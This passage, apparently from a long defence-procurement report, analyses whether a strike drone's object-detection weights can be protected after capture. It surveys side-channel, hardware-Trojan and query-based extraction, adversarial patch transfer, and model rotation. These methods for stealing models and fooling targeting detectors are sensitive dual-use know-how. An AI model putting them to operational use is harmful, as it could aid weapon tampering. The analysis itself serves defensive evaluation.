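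That would be enough to test the zebra stripes. The engineers could put plain and striped trucks on a simulated road, see which ones the Hornet selected, and then try other patterns. They would still have to check the most effective patterns outdoors, because a detector may respond differently to computer-generated trucks than to real ones.

His mention of data libraries suggests that the team also read some of the drone's files. "Libraries" could mean ordinary program code, maps, a list of object types or the model itself, and neither report mentions weights. "Simulated flight" is also ambiguous. If the engineers copied the software and ran it on their own computer, they must have had a runnable copy of the model and might have been able to extract its weights. If they connected the drone's own computer to a simulator, the weights could have stayed encrypted in storage.

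Better evidence could show which of these happened.

| Evidence | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Video of the original computer steering through a simulated landscape and selecting trucks | Device access |
| A correct list of the Hornet's object types | Some readable files, or patient testing of a running unit |
| New paint that Hornets miss much more often than the old stripes | A better attack, which could come from device access, the weights or a lucky guess |
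| Values from inside the network that match Perennial Autonomy's own copy | Access to the weights, or to the computer's memory while the model was running |
| The Hornet's model in a Russian drone that Ukraine recovers | A copied model, and white-box access if the copy is in a readable form |

Russia has little reason to publish the internal values, because doing so would let the manufacturer identify exactly which version had leaked. A copied model is more likely to be discovered, because Kuzyakin wants to apply what his team learned to Russian drones, and Ukrainian engineers examine the drones that Russia loses.

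## Can weights be protected from someone who holds the hardware?

Encryption may have kept the Hornet's weights from Russian engineers even if they could run its computer, and weapon makers have other ways to protect a model after capture. The US military uses the term "anti-tamper" for measures that prevent, delay or detect the extraction of critical technology from equipment in enemy hands.

In practice, encrypted weights have to be decrypted before a processor can use them to analyse an image, so something has to supply the key. A laptop's owner can type a password, but a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive the key from an operator. It has to carry the key along with the encrypted model, so an enemy who captures the drone gets both.

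### Hiding the key

Encrypting the stored model stops an enemy from reading it off a memory chip taken from a wreck. The key is typically a number of 128 or 256 bits, far too long to guess. But if the key is on the same drive as the model, anyone who copies the drive has everything needed to decrypt it. (Ukrainian officials say the Molniya's module had no encryption at all.)

A manufacturer can instead build the key into the processor or a separate security chip, with circuits that use the key but never output it. The captor then needs the original chip in working order, so a crash that destroys the chip also protects the model. If the chip survives, the captor can try to run a program on it that decrypts the model and copies it.

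Secure boot blocks programs that don't carry the manufacturer's digital signature. When the processor starts, code fixed in its circuits checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. Captors can get around this by finding a flaw in the signed software and taking control once it is running. They can also disturb the chip physically, for instance with a brief drop in voltage, so that it skips a check. The manufacturer can't repair a flaw in the fixed code of drones it has already built.

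Isolated execution limits the damage from flaws in other software by running the model in a part of memory that the camera driver, the radio software and even the operating system cannot read. These schemes often cover only the main processor, but a drone usually runs its detector on a graphics processor or a special accelerator. The decrypted weights may also pass through separate memory chips, which keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier attack that exploited this, called a cold-boot attack, which recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 but not the types of layer.

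Encrypting the working memory hides its contents, but not the pattern of reads and writes. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an attack that used this pattern to work out the architecture and parameters of encrypted models. Kurian and colleagues make a weaker claim about what appears to be the same attack, that it revealed the network's layout and which weights were zero.

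### Erasing the key, or never storing it

A drone can also destroy its secrets when a sensor detects an opened case or a hard impact. Wiping the encryption key is enough, and is much faster than wiping the model, because a key takes up 16 or 32 bytes and a small detection model takes up about ten million. The wipe still needs power and a working circuit, and a crash may cut the power or break the circuit.

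Loss of the radio link is a poor trigger because any jammer could then disable the drone on its final approach. A timer set to run out after the longest possible flight avoids this problem, provided the drone still has power when the timer expires.

The safest option is not to store the model on the drone, but the drone would then depend on the same radio link. A compromise is to store the model encrypted on the drone and have the crew load the key just before launch, into memory that is erased when it loses power. If the crash disconnects the battery, the captor gets an encrypted file and a computer that cannot run it. This denies the enemy both the weights and device access, as a successful wipe would.

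The compromise fails if the drone lands softly with its battery connected, or if the enemy overruns a launch site and takes the equipment that loads the keys. A PIN such as the one the VGI-9 requires could serve as the key, but a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values. A computer could try them all almost instantly unless the chip limited the number of attempts.

### Signals from a running chip

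A processor's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it is handling. A side-channel attack measures them to infer what the processor is computing. The attack can succeed even if the encryption and secure boot work perfectly, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them.

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) tried this on two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household devices. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) attacked two Nvidia Jetson modules, one from the same Orin family as the module in the Molniya. Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices.

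| Study | Device | Architecture | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | 8-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers | Recovered for very small networks | Recovered to a precision of about 0.01 |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Recovered for 18 models, 99.91% correct on average | Not attempted |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Known in advance | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
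| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | Known in advance | 316 parameters from one layer |

In all of these experiments, the researchers had a running device, knew what inputs it received and could place a sensor close to the chip. An enemy with a working captured drone could arrange the same conditions.

The architecture is much easier to recover than the weights because each type of layer produces its own long, distinctive signal. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used a $3 sensor on a graphics processor's power cable to recover a network's detailed layout. On the Edge TPU, the mistakes were small. In one network, for example, the method reported a layer of 965 nodes as having 963. It made no mistakes on the three object detectors in the test.

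At about three hours a layer, the method would take 13 days on the smallest of those detectors, which has 104 layers, and about a month on the largest, which has 242. It works by running many known models on the device and comparing their signals with the unknown model's. Secure boot would therefore hinder it, though a captor might be able to run the known models on another board of the same type.

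A vendor should not expect to keep the architecture secret from an enemy with a working unit. Losing that secrecy matters because attacks transfer better from surrogates that share the target's architecture, as with the deepfake detectors.

### Can anyone read all the weights this way?

To find a weight from emissions, an attacker feeds the device many known inputs, predicts how the signal would vary for each possible value of the weight, and keeps the value whose prediction best matches the measured signal. The attacker then moves on to the next weight, using the values already found.

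The evidence on microcontrollers is partly disputed. Batina and colleagues reconstructed networks including one with three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons. They also report recovering a weight on the 32-bit chip, but Kurian and colleagues, reviewing a later version of the work, list weight extraction on that chip as unsuccessful.

The Jetson results are more relevant to drones. Horvath and colleagues spent ten days recording signals from the Jetson Nano and needed up to 20 million recordings. After that, each weight took about six minutes to compute. At that rate, a small detector with 2.6 million weights would take one machine 30 years, or 1,000 machines 11 days if they could divide the work evenly. The team concluded that extracting a whole model was beyond its own resources but not beyond those of a state.

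Three of the same researchers have since helped produce a less alarming estimate. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that the Jetson experiment used random weights, whereas an enemy would want a trained model's weights. They simulated attacks on trained models, at first with noise-free measurements, and compared them with an attack on AES, a standard encryption method.

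| Target of the simulated attack | Recordings needed without noise |
|---|---|
| AES encryption key | Fewer than 10 |
| Image classifier with 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, with 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

The figures for the classifiers are for a copy as accurate as the original. Exact weights were harder to get, partly because of rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, and two different weights can produce identical signals. Weights in later layers of a trained network are also harder to recover because the values there vary less from image to image, which leaves the attacker less to compare.

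At the noise level the team estimated for the Jetson experiment, more than 12 million recordings gave the exact values of only 34% of the weights in a trained network's first layer, and under 2% in the second. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a device of this kind, and they doubt that better equipment and more recordings would be enough. *Guess My Weight* (2026), published a month earlier, aims to recover the exact value of a single weight, the first in the first layer.

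This is good evidence for the vendor, with one gap. The simulations used 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the team says models using integers may be easier to attack. Developers often convert models to 8-bit integers to run faster on small devices. On the Orin Nano, however, integers made the later layers harder to attack, because the chip combined four weights in each step and the attacker had to guess all four together, with about four billion possibilities.

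The AES result is less comforting because the stored model is encrypted, often with AES, and whoever finds the key gets every weight exactly. An enemy with good measuring equipment might therefore do better to attack the decryption step than the neural network. Real measurements are noisy, and makers of security chips have had decades to defend against such attacks, but the defence has to protect the key as well as the model.

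An enemy may not need all the weights, as *Kraken* (2026) also points out in its study of emissions from graphics processors. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest on labelled images. The more layers they had, the fewer images they needed and the better their adversarial examples transferred to the original model.

### A chip that transmits its own weights

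Some enemies could get the weights without capturing the hardware. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that assumes a chip's designer or factory has added a hidden circuit (a hardware Trojan). The circuit reads the weights from the chip's memory and hides one byte of them in the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission. Ordinary receivers work normally, while a special receiver within Wi-Fi range, perhaps 100 metres outdoors, collects the bytes.

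The team calculated that the weights of YOLO11n, a small object detector, would leak in 56 minutes. If the signal were weak, correcting errors would require nine repetitions and take more than eight hours. The demonstration used a real radio link, but the board had no AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside.

Encrypting the stored model would not help, because the circuit reads the weights after decryption. The enemy would need to influence the chip's manufacture and have a receiver near a device that transmits for long periods. A strike drone flying in radio silence would leak nothing this way, but one that spends hours connected to Wi-Fi at a training ground might. The threat is most plausible for weapons built from foreign electronics, such as the Russian V2U, which has a Chinese circuit board.

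### A locked drone still answers

Even if the key is safe in the chip, secure boot has no flaws and nobody can read the weights from emissions, someone who captures a working drone has device access and can test it in private. At 30 frames a second, they can test it on 2.6 million images a day.

A manufacturer could limit how many images a captor can run through the model. A strike drone flies only once, so its chip could refuse to decrypt the model after, say, two hours of use. That would still allow 216,000 images, far more than the 1,000 or so that a query attack on a classifier typically needs, and each additional captured drone would allow another 216,000. But the limit could prevent the captor from copying the model, which takes many more queries.

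The linear model from the discussion of transfer, s = w·x + b, shows how a captor could copy the weights. If the unit displays the score s for a 784-pixel image, 785 suitable images give 785 equations, enough to solve for all 784 weights and b. If it displays only "tank" or "no tank", the captor can search for the smallest change in each pixel that flips the answer. About 16 answers per pixel, or roughly 12,500 in total, would determine the weights to 16-bit precision, apart from a common scale that does not affect the direction of an attack. A camera running at 30 frames a second would capture 785 images in 26 seconds and 12,500 in seven minutes.

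In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers could copy simple models from commercial prediction services by solving equations of this kind. Neural networks are harder to copy, but many behave like a patchwork of linear models. A common type of neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line, so the network's output bends wherever a neuron switches on. An attacker can work back to the weights by locating these bends.

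Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) credit Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Extraction meets Distillation*, with a method that does this from numerical outputs and with later work that uses only the predicted label. According to Qaiss and colleagues, such attacks have relied on high-precision (typically 64-bit) arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks. The attacks do not apply to the team's own eight-layer classifier, which uses 16-bit numbers and is still far smaller than most detectors.

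The experiments by Biswas and colleagues show that exact copying from labels is still a long way off. Their software read gradients, values inside the network and some of the true weights, none of which a captor with a locked drone would have. Even with this help, their copies of two classifiers trained on small photographs gave the same answer as the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. Copies of much smaller artificial networks agreed at least 98.9% of the time, but the team stresses that agreement does not prove the weights match.

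Other researchers are removing some of the remaining restrictions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does so for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats a published defence against this kind of copying.

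An enemy doesn't need an exact copy of the model to hide a tank, though. A surrogate trained on the labels the model outputs, like those Papernot's team built, may be enough. The team attacked simpler models than a drone's detector, but its method doesn't depend on finding bends or on the precision of the arithmetic.

### What if the unit only steers?

Some drones show a captor only a turn to the left or right, without bounding boxes or confidence scores, so each test reveals less. Biswas and colleagues note that a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, so a choice between "lock" and "no lock" carries at most one bit.

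Suppose a detector has 2.6 million weights of 8 bits each, and the captor knows nothing about them in advance. At one bit per frame, the captor would need at least eight days to collect enough information to specify them all. The actual time would be much longer, because most answers would give the captor no new information. But if the developer started from a public backbone and changed it little, the captor would already know most of the model.

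A steering command can carry more than one bit, since it also indicates where the software has placed the box. That adds little for the captor, who put the tank in the picture and already knows roughly where it is. The confidence score would be more useful, because it would show whether a new pattern had brought the detector closer to missing the tank.

Judging a pattern by the drone's steering also makes each test slower. The tracker may keep the drone on course for several frames after the detector loses the tank, so the captor has to wait to see whether the pattern has worked. If each test took five seconds of simulated flight, 1,000 tests would take 83 minutes instead of 33 seconds, which is still a short time for an army. The captor might also open the unit and intercept the detector's output before it reaches the flight controller, unless both run on the same chip.

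### Why cheap drones go without

Mohammadi and colleagues list drones among the devices especially exposed to side-channel attacks because people can get hold of them, and note that such devices often have little tamper resistance and tight budgets. Nvidia responded to the Jetson findings by recommending that users prevent physical access, which the maker of an attack drone cannot do.

The price of parts is probably not the main obstacle for a drone like the Hornet. If a security chip cost $50, fitting one to each of 10,000 Hornets would cost $500,000, less than 1% of the drones' total price. The same chip would be a much larger share of the cost of a small drone made from plywood or hobby parts.

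Accidental erasure could cost just as much. If a faulty sensor wiped the key on 1% of flights, 100 of those 10,000 Hornets would fail, a loss of $600,000 in drones alone. A more sensitive sensor would detect more tampering but also wipe more keys during rough handling or hard launches. Crews who had seen accidental wipes might disable the sensor.

Protection against side channels can also slow the model down. Masking mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the signals no longer match the weights, and shuffling changes the order of the multiplications on each run. Batina and colleagues warn that both defences take up chip area and reduce performance. If masking halved the frame rate from 30 to 15 a second, a Hornet diving at 200 kilometres an hour would travel 3.7 metres between frames instead of 1.9. The extra computation would also use more power and produce more heat, and sealing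 the module in resin to keep out probes would make that heat harder to remove. Developers may be able to add some protection to existing chips, as *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) aims to do.

Protecting the weights also makes drones harder to maintain. If every drone has its own key, a workshop can't simply move a storage drive from a damaged drone to another one. Secure designs also close the diagnostic ports that technicians use, and a unit that loses contact with the people who sign its software can't install an urgent update. A shared key avoids some of these problems, but an enemy who extracts it from one drone can decrypt the model from every drone that uses it.

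### How much time protection buys

The delay depends mostly on what the enemy wants. If the model is in an unencrypted file, an investigator with an intact drive can copy the weights in minutes. If the chip protects the key and secure boot holds, the same investigator might need weeks to work out the architecture, and no one has demonstrated a way to recover all the weights from emissions. But the enemy could start testing camouflage on the unit as soon as someone connected it to a simulator.

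Whether it is worth limiting an enemy to querying a captured device, without access to the model's weights, depends on the model. Against the hardened classifiers that Djilani and colleagues tested, attacks using only queries were much less effective than attacks using the weights, and attacks built on ordinary surrogate models were less effective still. Protecting the weights of such a classifier could matter a great deal, and so could using a key that is erased when the device loses power, but secrecy would add little protection for a model like RAND's undefended network.

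The protection also has to hold on every drone the enemy recovers. If the enemy had an independent 1% chance of extracting the model from each captured drone, it would have a 63% chance of extracting it from at least one of 100. In practice the chances are not independent, since a flaw in the boot code would expose every drone of that design. Protecting the drones also does not secure the developer's own computers, where engineers train the model and keep the original weights.

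## Does replacing the model restore its secrecy?

The vendor also proposes to train a new model every month or two and load it onto every drone, which would leave an enemy who had captured the old weights with an out-of-date copy. Armed forces do something similar with encrypted radios, changing the keys on a schedule so that a key lost with one radio soon becomes useless. Whether this works for weights depends on how soon the enemy captures a drone whose weights it can read, and on how much the new model differs from the old one.

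### How long a model stays secret

Suppose that each sortie has a chance p of leaving the enemy a module with readable weights, and that the losses are independent. The chance of at least one such loss in n sorties is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 2,000 sorties, this comes to about 86% if p is 1 in 1,000 and 18% if p is 1 in 10,000. No public source gives the true value of p. Ukraine reportedly used about 110 Hornets a day in the summer of 2026, and at that rate 2,000 sorties would take 18 days.

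Losing one drone is enough to expose the model, because mass-produced drones normally carry identical weights. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a security camera in a bank vault. An attacker cannot experiment on that camera, but can buy a cheap home camera that runs the same neural network and prepare the attack on it.

The exposure window is the time during which an enemy has a working attack on the model then in service. Let T be the number of days between replacements, τ the average wait for the first readable capture, and b the number of days the enemy needs to turn the weights into a working attack. If captures come at a constant average rate, the wait follows an exponential distribution. When T is longer than b, the average number of exposed days per model is

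(T − b) − τ(1 − e^(−(T − b)/τ))

The first term is the exposure if the enemy captured a drone on the first day, and the second subtracts the average wait. The table uses invented values of 20 days for τ and 15 for b. (A fleet that flew 50 sorties a day with p at 1 in 1,000 would have a τ of 20 days.)

| New model every | Chance of a working attack before replacement | Average exposed days | Share of time exposed |
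|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 89% | 27 | 45% |
| 30 days | 53% | 4 | 15% |
| 15 days | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Frequent replacement looks very effective here because the enemy spends most of a short cycle waiting for a capture and preparing the attack. But the formula assumes that the force updates every drone on the same day, that nobody steals the model from its developer, and that the enemy starts from nothing each time. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a team that has already attacked one version has its tools ready. If its next attack takes three days instead of 15, a 30-day cycle leaves the fleet exposed for 12 days instead of four. If the old attack also works on the new model, replacement does not end the exposure.

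### What a new model inherits from the old one

A new radio key is random, so the old key reveals nothing about it. But a new detector has to find the same kinds of tanks as the old one, so its developer will probably train it on most of the same pictures, and may start from the same backbone or from the old model itself. The captured model could then be a better surrogate for the new one than any the enemy has had before.

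Bolun Wang and colleagues demonstrated this risk in 2018, in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, for "student" models that others had fine-tuned from a public "teacher" network. They altered an image until the teacher gave it nearly the same internal description as a different image, and the students then confused the two. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes attacks that are also meant to make fine-tuned models give one chosen wrong answer, and to keep working after the fine-tuning.

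Even fine-tuning all of a model's weights may not restore its secrecy. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks on a shared public backbone remained highly effective against models fine-tuned this way. Mamede and colleagues concluded from their work on deepfake detectors that fine-tuning does not erase weaknesses inherited from pretraining. A vendor who replaces a model with a fine-tuned version of it has probably not restored much secrecy.

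Retraining the model from random starting weights does more to restore secrecy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied a network that Gmail used to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the weights, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. Such attacks succeeded 90% of the time when they changed ten bytes. The team then tried the simplest remedy, which was to train a network of the same design with different random numbers. Attacks built on one such network fooled another 35% of the time.

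Most of that gain disappeared when the attacker trained more networks and attacked them all together. The team also made transfer harder by varying the target's architecture and by changing which bytes of the file it read, but an attacker with enough substitute networks could still succeed more than 90% of the time against the change in bytes. An enemy with a captured drone would know the old design but would still need suitable training pictures to build those substitutes.

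Pedestrian detection is closer to spotting tanks than file-type identification is, and work on it suggests the same conclusion. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes adversarial patches made for one detector and tested on others, including several versions of YOLO (a popular series of fast detectors), Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based D-DETR.

| Patch made for | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
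| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO versions | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO versions | 74–75% |

A force that replaced one YOLO version with another might therefore gain little, while a change of design could help a good deal. The direction of the change also matters, because if the enemy had captured D-DETR, a switch to YOLO would leave most of the patches working. A change of design is not dependable either, because *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports successful transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN as well as between YOLO versions.

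*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the vendor better support. The team attacked an image classifier trained on ten classes, then updated it in steps until it covered 100. The attacks were meant to produce one particular wrong answer, and most of them quickly became less effective. An older method, MIFGSM, averaged about 21% success on each of two sets of photographs. An attack the team designed to outlast updates averaged 50% on one set and 30% on the other.

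The attack's success depended heavily on how the developer updated the model. Under one method that trains each version to imitate its predecessor, the durable attack succeeded about 84% of the time on both sets, but under another method of this kind it succeeded only 36% and 22% of the time. The team left out attacks that aim for any wrong answer, reasoning that a large enough alteration can mislead the updated models anyway. Hiding a tank is closer to that easier task, so these results probably overstate how much protection a vendor's updates would provide.

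The effect of capturing a hardened model is less clear. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports, from 36 models, that adversarial examples built on hardened models transfer significantly better than those built on ordinary ones. That would make a hardened drone more valuable to capture. But Djilani and colleagues found that a hardened surrogate could do worse than an ordinary one against an ordinary target. If both results hold, the value of a captured hardened model depends on the attack and on what replaces it.

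### Different models on different drones

A force can also vary its models across the fleet, so that one capture exposes only some of the drones. Suppose it gives ten variants to equal shares of the fleet and replaces them all every 60 days. If the enemy captures a readable drone every 20 days on average, it captures any particular variant every 200 days on average. By the same formula, each drone is exposed for about five days in 60, instead of 27 with a single model. This is also less exposure than with a single model replaced every 30 days, provided that attacks do not carry over between variants.

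Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, measured how often an attack developed on one copy of a model also works on another. They trained ten copies of a classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and attacked each copy by querying it. In five of six tests, between 5% and 8% of the alterations that fooled one copy also fooled another, and in the sixth test 27% did. They also inserted a small component that pulls the attacker's search towards different false solutions in each copy. This cut the rate to between 0.5% and 9%, required no extra training, and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

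These low rates are partly due to the attacks, which look for the smallest alteration that fools the attacker's own copy. Such alterations transfer badly, as the early experiments on handwritten digits showed. Shumailov and colleagues tested transfer between two networks that had the same design but different starting weights. An attack that makes minimal changes left the second network 88% accurate, while one that makes much larger changes left it 10% accurate. Someone painting a tank can make large changes, so independent training alone would probably protect the other variants less than the tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest.

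A developer can instead train the variants to have different weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, trained sets of three to eight classifiers together, penalising them whenever an alteration that would fool one model also raised another's loss. Attacks then transferred much less between the models, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest either deploying the models at random or holding some back to release when an enemy learns to attack the current one. For the ministry, such a reserve is the closest thing to a set of spare keys. But it has to come from a single training run, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of models. A thief who reached the developer's computers could take the whole reserve at once.

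The protection also weakens as losses mount. After 60 days, the enemy in the example would hold two or three of the ten variants on average, and could use them as an ensemble against the rest. In a preliminary test of such pooling, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that their defence weakened gradually as the attacker combined more copies. Even then, variety makes things harder for a tank crew, which can paint only one pattern on its tank and does not know which variant will arrive.

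### Secret keys and random changes

Some designs put an actual key into the network. In the Sitatapatra system, the key determines which internal values the network learns never to produce on ordinary images, and the network raises an alarm if those values appear. The researchers altered images to fool one keyed network, then tried them on another with a different key. Large alterations still made the second network misread most images, but set off its alarm about 99% of the time. A subtler attack reduced the second network's accuracy from 94% to 61% and set off almost no alarms. On a much smaller network, most of the large alterations also went undetected.

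Defenders can also use the keys to trace an attack to the model the attacker studied. With four keys and a mixture of attacks, software identified the right key 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With a single simple attack, it was right 72% of the time. A force that could do this from pictures of painted tanks would know which model variant to withdraw first. Shumailov's team recommends several dozen model families for mass-market devices, because a separate key for every cheap unit would be impractical.

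Nasr and colleagues scrambled the input itself, using one round of AES encryption and a secret key. An attacker who trained 512 networks with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time, and Google now uses the defence in Gmail. A new key with each release would make the previous model a poor surrogate for the new one, as the vendor's proposal requires. But a captured drone contains the current key, so the defence would do nothing until the next release. The team does not know whether it would work on harder tasks. A detector recognises shapes from the relation between neighbouring pixels, so scrambling them would probably reduce its accuracy far more than it reduced the file classifier's.

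Making the model behave randomly in flight is a weaker defence. A drone might resize each frame by a random amount, or switch off random connections in its network. Abdelnabi and Fritz note that attackers have since got past most defences of this kind, using techniques such as expectation over transformation, which designers of printed patches already need. An enemy who captures the drone also gets the program that makes the random choices.

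### Testing every release

The old model's test result does not carry over to its replacement. An updated model can be more accurate on average and still get some images wrong that the old version got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that these "negative flips" are most likely when developers add classes. A detector updated to recognise a new air defence vehicle might start to miss a truck it used to recognise.

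Hardening a model can also make some adversarial examples work that had failed before, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows. The paper proposes a training method that reduces these reversals but does not claim to eliminate them. Repeated hardening may not solve the problem either. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes successive rounds of creating patches and hardening detectors, then tests the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO models. Later patches did more damage than earlier ones in some setups and less in others.

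Flight tests with painted vehicles would probably be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The small classifier that Zhang, Xu and colleagues copied took about an hour to train on one graphics processor. A detector would take longer, but a defence ministry can buy processors more easily than it can add flight tests. Replacing ten variants every 30 days would mean about 120 new models a year. If each needed five days on a test range, the ministry would need 600 range days a year. It could test most variants in software and fly only a sample, but it might then miss a fault that appears only outdoors.

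Testing a replacement also takes time. A force that replaces its models on a fixed schedule can test the next one while the current one is in service, but if an attack is already working, each day of testing leaves the force exposed for another day. The ministry could avoid that delay by keeping a reserve of models that have already passed, though it would have to pay for the tests before knowing whether it would ever need the models.

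## Should a buyer presume that the enemy will hold the weights?

Replacing a model can shorten the exposure window but may not close it, so the ministry still has to decide what to assume about the enemy. The vendor would treat the weights as secret until somebody shows that they have leaked. The ministry could instead presume from the start that the enemy will get them, and test the drone on that basis. The argument for this presumption has four premises:

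- The force will lose drones where the enemy can recover them.
- At least one of those drones will yield readable weights.
- With the weights, the enemy can build a better attack than it could without them.
- The enemy can use that attack while the model, or a close relative of it, is still in service.

The premise about losses is the strongest, because a strike drone flies one way, towards the enemy, and many crash or miss. The enemy is likely to recover the weights from a wreck if the module is as open as the Molniya's, and much less likely to if the module loses its decryption key when the power goes. Developers do not always take precautions. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Whether the enemy gets the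 weights in time to use them depends on how often the force replaces its models and how much each new model inherits from the last.

The premise that having the weights improves the attack is the weakest, at least when the attacker works with paint and printed sheets, because almost all the evidence for it comes from altered image files.

All four premises have to hold before a leak does any harm. If the ministry put their probabilities at 100%, 60%, 50% and 50%, the chance of harm would be only 15%. The ministry can still prepare for a leak it doesn't expect. Ten thousand drones at $6,000 each cost $60 million, and an attack that made half of them miss would waste $30 million. A 15% chance of losing $30 million is an expected loss of $4.5 million. A test costing a few hundred thousand dollars would be worth paying for if it had a fair chance of changing what the ministry bought.

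### What the weights add against a detector

Holding the weights helped an attacker greatly in one experiment on altered photographs and much less in another. Lei and colleagues altered 500 images to fool a detector whose weights they had, and its mean average precision fell from 33.5% to 0.02%. A standard attack built on that detector lowered the mean average precision of a second one, with a different backbone, only from 53.7% to 45.0%. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), an attacker could do most of the damage without the target's weights. Images made to fool other detectors cut one YOLOv8 model's score from 33.3 to 2.9, and even the most resistant detector in that comparison fell from 32.5 to 8.6.

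Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, made the comparison with patches on car roofs, which is closer to the ministry's problem. Their attacker without the weights had the defender's training images and the public detector that the defender had started from. They measured the detector's average confidence in each car, and the usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. They also trained a hardened version of the detector by blacking out the background of training images and pasting patches of random pixels onto the cars.

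| Detector and scene | No patch | Patch made without the weights | Patch made with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, side street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training, car park seen from a drone | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Hardened, side street | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Hardened, car park seen from a drone | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

On the side street, both patches pushed the ordinary detector's average below the threshold, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented the failure. In the car park, only one of the two patches did, so secrecy might decide whether the detector passes. The hardened detector's average stayed above the threshold in every row, although the strongest of several further white-box attacks on the street scene lowered it to 0.48. These averages come from small sets of images (63 test images for the street), and results for individual cars varied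 widely.

The team inserted these patches into the images digitally. When they printed the patch made without the weights and fixed it to real cars, the ordinary detector's confidence was 0.38, almost the same as in the altered images. They report no results for a printed patch made with the weights, so the experiment does not show how much more effective having the weights would make a patch outdoors.

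### Kerckhoffs's principle

Armies faced a similar question about ciphers in the nineteenth century. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a cipher that commanders could use over a long period. One was that the system had to work without being secret, and the enemy had to be able to capture it without causing harm. Another was that correspondents had to be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

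Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. He argued that if too many people held them, the enemy could capture a set in any engagement in which one of those people took part. He thought this risk was reason enough to condemn code dictionaries, even if no clerk took bribes. He also knew that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Lerida and Mequinenza.

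A detector's weights are more like a codebook than a cryptographic key. They are bulky, thousands of drones may carry identical copies, and every drone takes them into battle.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon made the principle an explicit assumption of his mathematics: "the enemy knows the system being used". Expecting the objection that an enemy often does not know, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a system's owner must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that an opponent discovers one's strategy.

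Computer-security specialists have since applied the idea well beyond ciphers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, describe a broad consensus that relying on a hidden design is risky and can create a false sense of security. Openness lets more people find and report faults. A longer version of the paper adds that the vulnerability is the flaw itself rather than any particular attack, so hiding a flawed system does not stop an attacker from finding the flaw. They object to secrecy as the main protection, but concede that keeping a design secret may make an attacker's work harder if it already has all the best defences.

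The ministry could follow this advice without publishing anything. Its own testers can receive the weights under the same rules as other military secrets, and the force can keep hiding them from everyone else.

### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

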